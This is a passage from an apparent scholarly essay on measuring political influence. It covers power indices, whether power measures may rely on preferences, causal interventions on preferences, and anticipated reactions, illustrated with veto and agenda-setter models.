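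Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also argue that people designing a voting rule may care more about success than about influence. They define power as the ability to get what you want. How close the outcome is to your preference is a reasonable measure of that ability, but not of how much the outcome depends on your preference.

### Inclinations and votes

So far, we have assumed that everyone votes according to their own preferences. But people sometimes vote against their inclination because they defer to someone else. The Hoede–Bakker index, from 1982, allows for this by separating how people are inclined to vote from how they decide to vote.

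Each person starts with an inclination, +1 for yes or −1 for no. An influence function, B, turns the list of inclinations, i, into a list of votes, Bi. A second function, gd, turns the votes into a group decision, which is again +1 or −1. Person k's index, as Grabisch and Rusinowska (2007) give it in *Influence Indices*, is the average group decision over all the lists in which k is inclined to say yes:

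HBₖ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum of gd(Bi) over all lists i with iₖ = +1

This version assumes that reversing everyone's inclination would reverse the decision. A generalised version, which does not need this assumption, is half the difference between the average decision when k leans towards yes and the average decision when k leans towards no.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom decide by majority, and Tom always votes the way Ruth is inclined. Whenever Ruth is inclined to say yes, she and Tom both vote yes and the proposal passes, so her Hoede–Bakker index is 1. When Sam is inclined to say yes, the proposal passes only half the time, so his index is 0, and so is Tom's. The Penrose–Banzhaf index for the votes would be 1/2 for all three. Tom's vote is pivotal whenever Ruth and Sam disagree, but his inclination never changes the outcome. Since influence is about preferences, the Hoede–Bakker index comes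 closer to measuring it. When all combinations of inclinations are equally likely, its generalised version is the Penrose–Banzhaf index with inclinations in place of votes.

Grabisch and Rusinowska object that the influence function can't be seen from the index, since Ruth would also score 1 if Tom thought for himself and the rules let Ruth decide alone. They therefore measure the influence of one person on another separately. Their "possibility" index is the share of cases, among those where two people have opposite inclinations, in which the second votes the first one's way. It is 1 for Ruth's influence on Tom and 1/2 for Sam's, even though Tom ignores Sam, because Tom follows Ruth and she agrees with Sam in half of these cases.

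Their "certainty" index avoids this by counting only cases in which the influencing person stands alone against everyone else. It gives Ruth 1 and Sam 0. But if a woman follows her three colleagues only when they are unanimous, none of them can sway her alone. The index is then 0 for each, even though each can change her vote when the other two agree. We would avoid both mistakes by reversing one person's inclination, keeping the others' fixed, and checking whether the vote changes.

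### Should a measure of power ignore preferences?

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject the whole approach. They hold that a measure of someone's power must not refer to that person's own preferences. They call this their "core theorem", though they acknowledge that it isn't a theorem in the formal sense. The argument, which also forms a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004), runs roughly as follows:

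1. Power is an ability to affect outcomes. A person has it if some action open to her would bring about an outcome that would not occur without it.
2. Being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island with a laptop, would rather read *Treasure Island* than watch a Wagner opera. He is still able to watch the opera.
3. If a phobia makes someone truly incapable of choosing an action, that action was never open to her. We should remove it from the list of her possible actions, which changes the description of the situation. Her preferences among the remaining actions still have no bearing on what she can do.
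4. Having a power is different from exercising it. Salt is soluble even while it is dry.

Braham and Holler conclude that a person's power depends on the "game form", meaning the actions open to each player and the outcomes they lead to, and not on how anyone would choose to play. The Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices meet this requirement. Braham and Holler leave open whether other people's preferences may enter the measure.

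In the agenda-setter example, the voters are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the setter proposes 0.4 and gets exactly the four votes he needs. The voter at 0.9 could defeat the proposal by voting no. She never would, because she much prefers 0.4 to 0, and the outcome's sensitivity to a small change in her preference is 0. In Braham and Holler's view, calling her powerless for that reason would confuse unwillingness with inability.

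The reply, *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, starts from the idea that people respond to one another. The Penrose–Banzhaf index has the same form as a measure engineers use for the importance of a component in a machine. Unlike components, voters and governments anticipate what others will do. What a person can bring about depends on how others act, which depends partly on what they think she wants. Napel and Widgrén cite Muammar Gaddafi, who had more options once the US government believed that his aims had changed.

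The voter at 0.9, for example, can bring about an outcome of 0 only by surprising the setter. If he had known she would vote no, he would have proposed 0.2, which the other four would have accepted. Listing her possible actions while holding the setter's proposal fixed therefore gives a misleading picture of the outcomes she can bring about.

Napel and Widgrén also object that abilities come in degrees. Plutonium and the form of xenon used in lung scans can both cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. To say how much power someone has, rather than just whether she has any, we need to weight the situations in which she could make a difference. Napel and Widgrén would give no weight to situations that could never arise among people pursuing their own aims, and identifying those situations requires assumptions about preferences.

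Their last objection is to the third premise's distinction between phobias and preferences. Suppose one person avoids lifts because of claustrophobia and another because she wants the exercise. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from the first person's options but not from the second's. But strong dislikes and phobias lie on a continuum, with no obvious point at which an option should be removed.

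The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power concerns outcomes, not the satisfaction people get from them, and this is a good reason to reject Steunenberg's index as a measure of power. They also accept that preference-free measures work well in a large election, where hardly anyone reacts to a single voter's preference. The fourth premise does not count against expected sensitivity, because expected sensitivity covers potential influence just as Nagel's definition does.

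The second premise does separate ability from influence, but how often the two differ depends partly on which changes of preference we consider. If the voter at 0.9 had wanted 0.1 instead, the second-lowest ideal point would have been 0.1, and the outcome would have been 0.2 instead of 0.4. So she has some influence through large changes of preference, though none through small ones.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg defend the use of preferences with a different example. Three legislators vote in turn on whether to raise their own salaries, and two votes are enough to pass the raise. Each wants the raise but would rather be on record as opposing it. The first can safely vote against, because the other two will then both vote in favour to secure the raise. An analysis of the rules alone misses this advantage of going first, because it treats the three as equals, since each is pivotal when the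 other two split.

However, that advantage is a matter of success. No single legislator's preference affects whether the salaries rise. If the first legislator had opposed the raise, the other two would still have passed it. If the second or third had opposed it, the first would have had to vote for it, and it would still have passed. The preferences of the second and third therefore affect whether the first can avoid voting for the raise.

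## Whether a preference can be changed in a causal model

Napel and Widgrén's measure shifts one person's ideal point and holds everyone else's fixed. This is easy to do in a causal model, where we replace the equation for that person's ideal point with a number. But the replacement may not describe anything that could happen to a real person, because whatever changes people's minds tends to change other things as well.

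### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward set out what counts as an intervention in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote his definition, which has four conditions. Let C be the supposed cause and E the supposed effect. A variable I is an intervention variable for C with respect to E if:

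1. I causes C.
2. I works as a switch: when it is on, C no longer depends on its other causes.
3. Every causal path from I to E passes through C.
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes E by a path that bypasses C.

Suppose C is a councillor's ideal point for a speed limit and E is the limit that the council adopts. The first condition is easy to meet, because a near miss with a lorry might change her ideal point from 50 km/h to 30 km/h.

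The second requirement, that the intervention cut the preference off from its usual causes, is harder to meet. A councillor's ideal point would have to stop depending on her commute, her party and what she reads, and ordinary persuasion only adds another influence to these. If she wanted 30 whatever she learned, she would no longer be weighing reasons. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, reports that the philosopher John Campbell thinks the demand for such "surgical" changes has to be amended for psychology.

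The near miss breaks the third condition if her colleagues hear about it and change their votes too. The fourth condition fails if campaigners approach her mainly in years with many accidents, since accidents also sway the rest of the council. Tossing a coin to decide whom to approach would prevent this.

Few everyday events meet all four conditions, but the intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the moon's effect on the tides. Any process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly. Woodward still accepts that the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what they would do if only the moon's pull changed. We can likewise use a model of how the council votes to work out what would happen if only the councillor's preference changed, though we have much less reason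 to trust that model than Newton's theory.

### Preferences as dispositions to choose

If we define preferences by choices, as Samuelson suggested, then preferring 30 to 50 is just being disposed to vote for 30 over 50. It is then unclear how the preference could cause the vote.

Baumgartner and Gebharter analyse this kind of problem with a mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing, so nothing can alter the folding without altering the cells. A touch breaks the third condition because it affects both together, rather than affecting the cells through the folding. In the same way, if a preference consists of a tendency to vote, nobody can intervene on the preference to see what happens to the tendency.

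In 2011 Woodward relaxed his definition to allow paths through whatever the cause consists of or depends on non-causally. A preference presumably depends on the state of the brain, so nobody could change it while keeping the brain exactly as it was. The relaxed definition doesn't require this. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the definition now lets in too much, because the folding counts as a cause of the cell changes that make it up. They would also require that some possible intervention changes the cause strictly before it changes the effect.

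A speed limit meets this requirement. The councillor can be disposed on Monday to vote for a limit of 30 and cast her vote on Wednesday, but the limit changes only after her colleagues have voted too. So even if preferences are dispositions, they are distinct from the outcomes used to define influence.

However, treating preferences as dispositions to vote would make it hard to distinguish influence from the effects of behaviour. Dahl's chameleon, who votes with the expected majority, would count as preferring whatever he voted for, and in a close vote he would have influence. To avoid counting him as influential, we have to treat a preference as a state of mind that helps to cause choices. Rescorla (2018) argues in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* that psychologists already treat such states as causes, because they explain what people do by specifying how it would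 have differed if an intervention had altered their psychological states.

### Changing beliefs and moods as well

An intervention is "fat-handed" if it affects the outcome along two or more causal paths. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that interventions on psychological variables are usually fat-handed, because researchers can change thoughts and feelings only indirectly, through instructions and other stimuli. For example, nobody can currently make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety.

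In some experiments on self-control, participants resist eating cookies and then work on a hard puzzle. If they do badly, they may have used up their self-control, or they may be frustrated about the cookies. Self-reports are too indirect to settle which states the cookie task changed.

The same thing can distort a measurement of influence. Suppose a campaigner shows the councillor a study that finds 50 km/h as safe as 30 km/h. Her ideal point rises by 20 km/h and the council's limit rises by 8 km/h, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.4. But she also passed the study to two colleagues, and the change in their preferences accounts for 6 km/h of the council's increase. The change in her own preference accounts for the other 2 km/h, so her sensitivity is 0.1.

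This makes influence hard to measure, but it is still well defined. Unlike the folding and the cells, the councillor's preference and her colleagues' beliefs are separate, so a more precise intervention could change one without the other. Eronen and Bringmann expect clearer concepts and better measurements to make more precise interventions possible. Side effects bias the estimate only if they affect the outcome by another path. If the study puts her in a good mood, for example, the estimate is unaffected as long as her mood affects nobody's vote.

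Randomisation also helps, but mainly in studying groups. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that researchers can realistically hold other factors fixed only at the group level, and that group results do not show what causes what in an individual. If half the councillors have a sensitivity of 0.2 and the other half 0, the average sensitivity measured in an experiment would be 0.1, which is not the sensitivity of any councillor.

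Changing only a preference in the model can also make it conflict with the person's beliefs and values. Suppose the councillor wants 30 because she believes it saves lives. If we change only her ideal point, to 50, she wants a limit that she believes will kill people, and she has no reason to want it. It makes more sense to change something she cares about, for instance by giving short journeys more weight, and let her ideal point follow. This doesn't require changing her beliefs, but more than one change in her values would take her to 50.

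### Several ways to have the same preference

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines show why this matters with a hypothetical case about cholesterol. In it, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers don't know this and measure only total cholesterol.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
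| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall risk is about 48%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could cut the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it is done. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single figure and wouldn't show that another drug would have produced a different one. They think it is more honest to report the whole range, to weight the possibilities by their probability, or to answer "can't tell".

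"If her favourite had been different" can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose seven residents choose between a library, a pool and a park. If no option has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choices. Three residents want the library, and Maya and three others want the pool, so the pool wins by four votes to three. If Maya had wanted the park instead, it would have dropped out and her vote would have gone to her second choice. The pool would still have won if she had ranked it second, and otherwise the library would have won.

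An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect. In another version of the cholesterol example, a medium total gives a 30% risk of heart disease whichever type of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, although its effect on a disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous. Similarly, if the residents counted only first choices and settled ties in favour of the library, the library would win whatever Maya ranked second. If the rest of her ranking does matter, we can specify it in full. In Napel and Widgrén's agenda-setter example, the ideal point already determines the ranking, so this ambiguity does not arise.

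Real preferences can be ambiguous in less obvious ways, because one description may cover several states of mind. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) discusses the symptom "impaired concentration", which can mean that a patient's mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt her, or that she drifts off topic. These have different causes and effects. "Wanting a low speed limit" might likewise cover a wish for quiet and a fear of accidents. If the council offers a quieter road surface, a resident who wants quiet may drop her demand, but one who fears accidents will not. Anyone measuring influence should therefore specify which of these preferences they mean, or give a range.

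### Preferences that people form when asked

Some people may have no definite preference until someone asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although both figures carry the same information. Their preferences also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing an option can also lead people to value it more. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference is itself an intervention.

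A preference doesn't have to be stable to have a value at a given moment. A resident might favour a speed limit of 30 after a question about accidents and 40 after one about journey times, but she still has an ideal point each time. Similarly, the gas level in a grill can change from minute to minute, and we can still ask what would happen if it were higher now. For influence over a referendum, the relevant preference is the one the voter has when she votes, after reading the question on the ballot. We can keep the wording fixed and ask what would have happened if she had preferred the other option. How much the wording affects the result is a separate question.

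Some preferences are also easier to change than others. According to Kanwal and Tran, choices change later preferences mostly when the original preferences were weak or uncertain, and abstract values last longer than momentary wants. But a person's values and wants can conflict. A smoker may support a smoking ban at work because she wants to quit, and still want a cigarette during a meeting. If she votes according to her wish to quit, the ban may depend on that wish and not at all on her craving, so we need to specify which preference we are changing.

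None of this helps when a person has never considered an issue and never will. If we used what she would want after an hour's discussion, we would be measuring the influence of a preference she doesn't have.

### Does an intervention have to be possible?

The statistician Paul Holland summed up one strict view as "no causation without manipulation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulability, he and Donald Rubin objected to causes that nobody has a clear idea of how to change even in principle, but they did not require that anyone be able to change them in practice. Examples in this debate include race, gender and species. We have no idea what it would mean to turn a raven into a kitten, so on this view being a raven cannot cause anything.

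Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, defines interventions for any well-defined model in which each equation represents a mechanism that could change without the others. He does not require a process that could bring the change about. Taken at face value, this definition lets us set an animal to "kitten" instead of "lizard" and conclude that being a kitten causes warm blood. Pearl does see a limit in a model of the whole universe, because nothing remains outside it to intervene.

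Preferences mostly satisfy both views. The same person can want a limit of 30 this year and 50 next year, whereas an animal can't change from a raven into a kitten. Holland's objection is stronger against extreme changes. The question of what would have happened if a lifelong pacifist had wanted a war may have no clear answer, because so much else about her would have to be different.

Pearl's view is enough to define influence, since we can use a well-defined model to calculate the outcome for any preference we put into it. But we can do this even if the model's equations are wrong, and checking them usually requires evidence about what happens when preferences actually change.

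### Workable substitutes

One way to get this evidence is to pay people to want something, creating what experimental economists call an induced preference. Suppose five participants choose a number from 0 to 100 by majority vote. Each draws a card with a target on it and receives $20, less 20 cents for every unit between the group's number and the target. The targets are 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90. If the participants care only about money, they should settle on the median, 40. Changing the 40 to 50 should move their choice to 50, while changing the 90 to 80 should make no difference. An experimenter can run many groups with each set of cards to measure how far real decisions move.

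This design comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions. Shuffling the cards makes the targets independent of everything else about the participants, and large enough payments outweigh their other preferences. The cards should be private, or the others may react to a participant's card as well as to what she does. But payment does not always determine what people want. A participant who dislikes inequality might accept less money so that the person with the most extreme target loses less. The experiment also measures influence under a procedure, and a real council may behave differently under the same rules.

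Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare what happens when one office-holder replaces another. If a mayor who opposes a tram line gives way to one who supports it, the change in policy is some evidence about the influence of mayors. But a new mayor also brings different skills and allies, so the replacement is fat-handed. The voters who elected her may also have elected councillors who like trams. Comparing towns where a pro-tram candidate barely won with towns where one barely lost largely removes the problem of voters' views, because chance plays a large part in such close results. The comparison still can't separate the effect of a mayor's preference from the effects of her skills and allies.

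A third approach is a soft intervention, which adds a new influence on a variable without cutting the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of an experiment that pays people random amounts on top of their usual income. To influence preferences in this way, researchers could toss a coin to decide which districts canvassers visit. The visits might raise support for a tram from 40% to 50% on average, without determining what any particular resident wants.

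In the earlier example of the news source, the slope of policy on public opinion overstated the true effect, which was 0.2. Now add random canvassing, S, to the news coverage, M, and the other influences on opinion, N:

P = M + N + S

When canvassing (S) rises by one unit, opinion (P) rises by one and policy (X) by 0.2. Because S is independent of the news (M), dividing the change in policy by the change in opinion gives the correct effect, 0.2, even though the news still shapes opinion. A soft intervention therefore does not need to meet Woodward's second condition, but it does need to meet the others. If officials also responded directly to the canvassing by 0.1 per unit, the same calculation would wrongly give 0.3.

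Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, warns that psychological interventions tend to be soft and fat-handed, and that we don't know how far they support causal conclusions. In this linear example, the second path causes the error, and softness alone would not. If the effect of opinion on policy is not linear, the result also applies only to the range of opinion the canvassing covered.

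### Where the preferences came from

Because a full intervention cuts a preference off from its causes, measured influence does not depend on how people came to want what they want. Suppose a construction company owns the only newspaper in a town and uses it to persuade residents to want a bypass. Let M be what the owner wants, P what the residents want and X what the council does:

P = M

X = P

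To measure the residents' influence, we replace the equation for their preference, P, with a fixed value. If we set P to "no bypass", the council builds no bypass, so the residents have full influence. In a neighbouring town, the residents came to want a bypass after hearing all sides, and their council also does what they want. They have full influence too, because the towns differ only in the equation for P, which the intervention replaces.

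We can detect the owner's part by measuring his influence separately. If he had wanted no bypass, the residents would not have wanted one either, and the council would not have built it, so he has full influence as well. But this doesn't show that he manipulated anyone, because an engineer who persuaded the whole town with sound arguments would get the same score. To distinguish the two, we would have to know how the persuasion worked, for instance whether the newspaper printed lies.

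The measure can also overstate how much the residents could achieve in practice. If they turned against the bypass, the owner might run another campaign and win them back before the council voted. The intervention holds their new preference in place, so it leaves out the second campaign.

Some of the most important objections to existing preferences concern their origins. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. A woman whose upbringing taught her to want only low-paid work might have gotten a better job if she had wanted one. If so, her preference has a large influence on her career, but the measure leaves out how her upbringing shaped that preference. We could ask instead what she would have done with a different upbringing, but the answer would measure the influence of her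 upbringing rather than of her preference.

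## Anticipated reactions: when others adjust to what someone wants

A person's preference can affect an outcome before she acts on it, because other people may change their plans if they expect her to object. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He described how Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, was once asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when the public had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought this answer understated the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible steps, and they rarely had to reverse a policy because they usually guessed right.

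Friedrich's more serious example is the foreign secretary Lord Grey, who hesitated before the First World War to say whether Britain would fight beside France and Russia. Grey believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain would fight. Friedrich counted Grey's hesitation as an effect of the Liberal public's influence, even though the public never had to bring the cabinet down.

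According to his rule, a group that has forced even one reversal probably also influences many decisions in the same setting that nobody reverses. A single reversal is weak evidence of this by itself, because the Foreign Office could have ignored the public the rest of the time. The daily discussions are better evidence, but the officials might still have made the same choices if the public had wanted something else.

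Dahl's conditions for power exclude such cases, as Nagel objected. On an ordinary day the British public did nothing, so there was no action to count and no demonstrable connection between the public and the official who dropped a plan. Any protest would also have come after the plan. If we look at preferences instead of actions, the order is the usual one, because the public had its attitude before officials formed a belief about it and dropped the plan.

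### A president's veto

Suppose the possible policies run from 0 to 1, the existing policy is 0, and Congress wants 1. Congress sends the president one bill, and if he vetoes it, the policy stays at 0. The president's ideal point is p, and he accepts any policy up to 2p, twice his ideal point, like the voters in Napel and Widgrén's agenda-setter example.

If Congress knows p, it sends the highest bill that the president will sign, so the outcome is the smaller of 1 and 2p. At p = 0.3 the bill is 0.6. The table shows what would happen if he wanted something else.

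| President's ideal point | Outcome if the bill stays at 0.6 | Outcome if Congress adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (veto) | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 (veto) | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the bill is fixed, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing, but lowering it to 0.2, or even to 0.29, leads to a veto and lowers the outcome by 0.6. If Congress adjusts the bill to p, the shift to 0.29 lowers the outcome by only 0.02. The president's sensitivity is then 2 in both directions as long as p is below 0.5. Above 0.5 it is 0, because Congress already gets the 1 it wants.

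The president never vetoes anything in the last column. A historian who counted vetoes would conclude, like Crowe, that he hardly mattered.

Holding the bill fixed is still right for some questions, such as what happens if the president changes his mind after Congress has passed the bill and gone home for the year. The middle column gives that outcome. But if Congress normally learns what the president wants before it writes a bill, we should let it adapt when we calculate how much the law depends on his preferences.

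Economists who measure power by changing preferences generally let the other players adjust. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) replaces one player's preferences with another's, computes the new equilibrium, and measures how much worse it is by the first player's original preferences. It divides this loss by the loss the same replacement would cause if the first player's preferences always determined the outcome. With more than two players, it averages the result over the other players' preferences.

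In the veto game, a player's loss is the extra distance between the policy and the player's original ideal point. If the president had Congress's ideal point of 1, the bill would rise from 0.6 to 1. Its distance from his original ideal point of 0.3 would grow from 0.3 to 0.7, a loss of 0.4. If his preference always settled the outcome, the same change would move the policy from 0.3 to 1, a loss of 0.7. His score is therefore 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The same calculation gives Congress 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the bill had to stay at 0.6, a president who wanted 1 would still sign it, and his score would be 0.

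### Who knows about the change

A structural causal model does not ordinarily include people who revise their plans when they hear of an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds them in causal games, where each player's decision rule is a variable that can depend on the other players' rules and on everything else that defines the game.

An intervention can take two forms. Players know about a pre-policy intervention when they choose their rules, so we change the game and then solve it. They do not know about a post-policy intervention, so we solve the original game and then change the result.

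Hammond and his colleagues illustrate this with a worker who chooses whether to go to university and a firm that sees only that choice. Half of workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. A worker gains 5 from a job and loses 1 by going to university if he is hard-working, or 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard-working one away. In one equilibrium everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, so workers get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average.

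Now suppose a lottery sends half of the workers to university and keeps the other half out. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it goes on hiring only graduates. Graduates then get 3.5 on average and everyone else gets 0, so the overall average falls to 1.75. If the firm does know, it realises that a degree is no longer evidence of character. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everybody, and the workers' average rises to 4.25. Whether the lottery harms or helps workers on average therefore depends on whether the firm knows about it.

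Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference comes from what the players know, not from the order of events. The president might change his mind months before Congress writes its bill, but if Congress doesn't hear of it, the bill will still be 0.6.

If we let people adapt, the answer may no longer be a single number. The university game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. Hammond and his colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. A person's influence in such a game may also be a range.

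In the middle column of the table, the president reconsiders but Congress keeps its bill fixed, so this version of the veto game is strictly neither pre-policy nor post-policy. After a fully post-policy change, the president would also keep his old rule, "sign anything up to 0.6", and the outcome would stay the same whatever he now wanted. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cases like the middle column, where some players can see the change and others cannot.

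It can matter a great deal who those players are. Suppose the president comes to want 0.4 and tells only the Speaker of the House. If the Speaker writes the final text, she will set the bill at 0.8. If she writes the first draft and a Senate leader who hasn't heard the news writes the final text, he will cut the bill back to 0.6 because he fears a veto.

### Changes that nobody notices

If someone's preference changes and nobody else knows, the change can affect the outcome only through what that person does. A president who secretly comes to want 0.4 signs the same bill as before. He would veto the bill if he secretly came to want 0.2, so he has influence in one direction only.

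An intervention on someone's preference can be proper even if others find out what that person wants, as long as they learn it from the person or from something else that the preference causes. Woodward's third condition requires only that every path from the intervention to the outcome pass through the preference. If the president comes to want 0.4 and says so in a speech, and Congress raises its bill in response, the path passes through his preference.

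Laboratory experiments with induced preferences leave out most anticipated reactions when they keep participants' cards private, and include them when they show the cards to everyone.

In practice a preference usually becomes known in part. Suppose Congress bases its guess about the president half on what he really wants, which it picks up from his speeches and advisers, and half on his party's reputation, which stands at 0.2:

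g = 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.2

Congress treats its guess as certain and sends a bill of twice that guess. When the president's preference, p, is 0.3, the guess is 0.25 and the bill is 0.5. When p is 0.4, the guess is 0.3 and the bill is 0.6. The outcome's sensitivity to the president's preference is now 1, half of what it was when Congress knew p. In general, as long as he signs, this sensitivity is twice the weight that Congress gives to his real preference when it guesses.

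### Preferences wrongly attributed to someone

If that weight is 0, Congress relies only on the party's reputation and sends a bill of 0.4, whether the president wants 0.3 or 0.4. Congress is deferring to a preference he does not have. His real preference would matter only if it were below 0.2, because he would then veto the bill.

Over most of the range, the president's preferences have no influence on the outcome, because it would be the same if he wanted something else. His veto and his reputation do make a difference, since Congress cut its bill from 1 to 0.4 to accommodate him. The same point applies to Grey. If he had misjudged the Liberal public, and would have gone on misjudging it whatever it thought, then his hesitation was an effect of his own beliefs and the public had no influence over it.

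Václav Havel's essay about a Czech greengrocer under communism, which Lukes and Haglund discuss in *power and luck*, shows how far such deference can go. The greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" in his shop window because he knows what people expect of him and what he risks by standing out, not because he hopes to persuade anyone. Suppose the local party secretary has always thought these signs were silly but has never told anyone. The greengrocer doesn't know this and keeps the sign up, so the secretary's opinion of it has no influence, even though he is one of the people the greengrocer fears.

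The influence may then belong to whoever created the false impression. If a newspaper invented the president's reputation, the bill depends on what the newspaper's owner wanted. If the reputation comes from vetoes he cast in his first term, when he had different views, today's bill depends on his earlier preferences, not his present ones. Dowding treats reputation as a source of power that people sometimes gain by luck. Lukes and Haglund reply that people do not get reputations by chance but build them through their actions, their contacts with other powerful people and their access to the media. This is not always true, since a president can inherit a reputation from his party without doing anything. But their reply is a good reason to ask where a reputation came from before calling it luck.

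People also deliberately mislead others about their preferences. Suppose the president wants 0.3 but convinces Congress that he wants 0.15. Congress then sends a bill of 0.3, exactly what he wants. If he had wanted 0.4, he would have pretended to want 0.2 and gotten 0.4. Pretending lowers his sensitivity from 2 to 1. When Congress knew what he wanted, each step he took towards its position moved the bill two steps, but he was always just indifferent between signing and vetoing. High sensitivity is therefore not the same as control, since someone with a sensitivity of 1 can get exactly what she wants, and someone with a higher sensitivity can have her concessions exploited.

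### Voters' future wishes

Representatives often act on what they think voters will want at the next election. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this anticipatory representation and distinguishes it from the traditional promissory kind, in which voters expect representatives to keep their election promises. She argues that anticipatory representation does not meet the standards of accountability that theorists developed for promises, and that it needs different standards.

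Anticipated reactions also raise a question about causes, because later preferences can't change an earlier decision. Suppose a legislator must vote in March on a pension reform that 60% of her voters support. She expects support to fall to 45% by the election in November of the following year, so she votes against it. Her vote would stay the same if support instead rose to 70%, so the voters' future preferences have no influence over it, even if her forecast proves exactly right.

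Her voters' present preferences may have some influence. If 70% of them had supported the reform in March, she would have forecast 55% support and voted for it. Her vote therefore depends on what they want now, even though she is voting against what most of them want. But if she bases her forecast entirely on something else, such as the advertising she knows a pension fund has booked for the following autumn, her voters have no influence at this stage. The fund has influence instead, because she would have voted the other way if it had planned a different campaign.

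This result may seem unfair to anticipatory representation, which is appealing because representatives respond to what voters will think after having time to consider. A legislator who foresees this correctly may serve her voters better than one who follows the polls. In the terms used here, she gives them success without influence. To find out whether voters influence legislators in general, however, we can look beyond a single vote. Voters who tend to punish legislators for unpopular reforms give them a reason to forecast opinion. Voters already have that tendency in March, and legislators might vote quite differently if they did not.

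### Influence or luck?

The main argument for counting anticipated reactions as influence is that the outcome depends on what the person wants. A measure that ignores them is most wrong where threats are most effective, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Lukes and Haglund argue that acting has no special significance in the study of power, and that having to act can even be a sign of weakness. In the veto game, the president vetoes a bill only when Congress has failed to foresee what he wants.

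The president gets a milder bill without doing anything, which seems like luck in Barry's sense, but whether it is depends on what we hold fixed. If we take the bill of 0.6 as given, he gets 0.6 by signing it, and trying harder adds nothing. But if he were known to sign everything, Congress would send a bill of 1, which is 0.7 away from his ideal point instead of 0.3. The possibility of a veto therefore brings the bill 0.4 closer to his ideal point, even though he never uses it.

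Görlach and Motz describe a player who is only lucky. Two players divide a cake. With probability 0.9, the first player gets all of it and the game ends. Otherwise, the second player proposes a division, and if the first rejects it, neither gets anything. In equilibrium, the second player proposes to keep everything and the first accepts. The first player gets 90% of the cake on average, but the result would be the same if she wanted to give it all away, so Görlach and Motz give her a bargaining power of 0. Nobody adjusts to what she wants, whereas Congress writes its bill to suit the president.

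Dowding's "systematically lucky" capitalists are harder to classify, because part of their luck, in his account, is that politicians may fear that business will intervene. He also distinguishes powerful people from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. By that test, politicians who have good reason to fear business are responding to its power, and Dowding should not call the result luck. He allows that capitalists may be both powerful and lucky, but this case seems to be entirely one of power.

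Dowding's test and the causal definition of influence give different results when the fear is unfounded. Suppose a town council keeps parking charges low because a factory owner wants them low, and the councillors think he would otherwise move the factory, although he can't afford to. If he had wanted high charges, to keep the streets clear for his lorries, the council would have raised them. By Dowding's test he is lucky, since he could do nothing if the council defied him. By the causal definition he has influence, because the charges follow his wishes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second could mislead someone predicting what will happen next year, because his influence will last only until the councillors learn that he can't afford to move.

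## How large a change, in which direction, over how long

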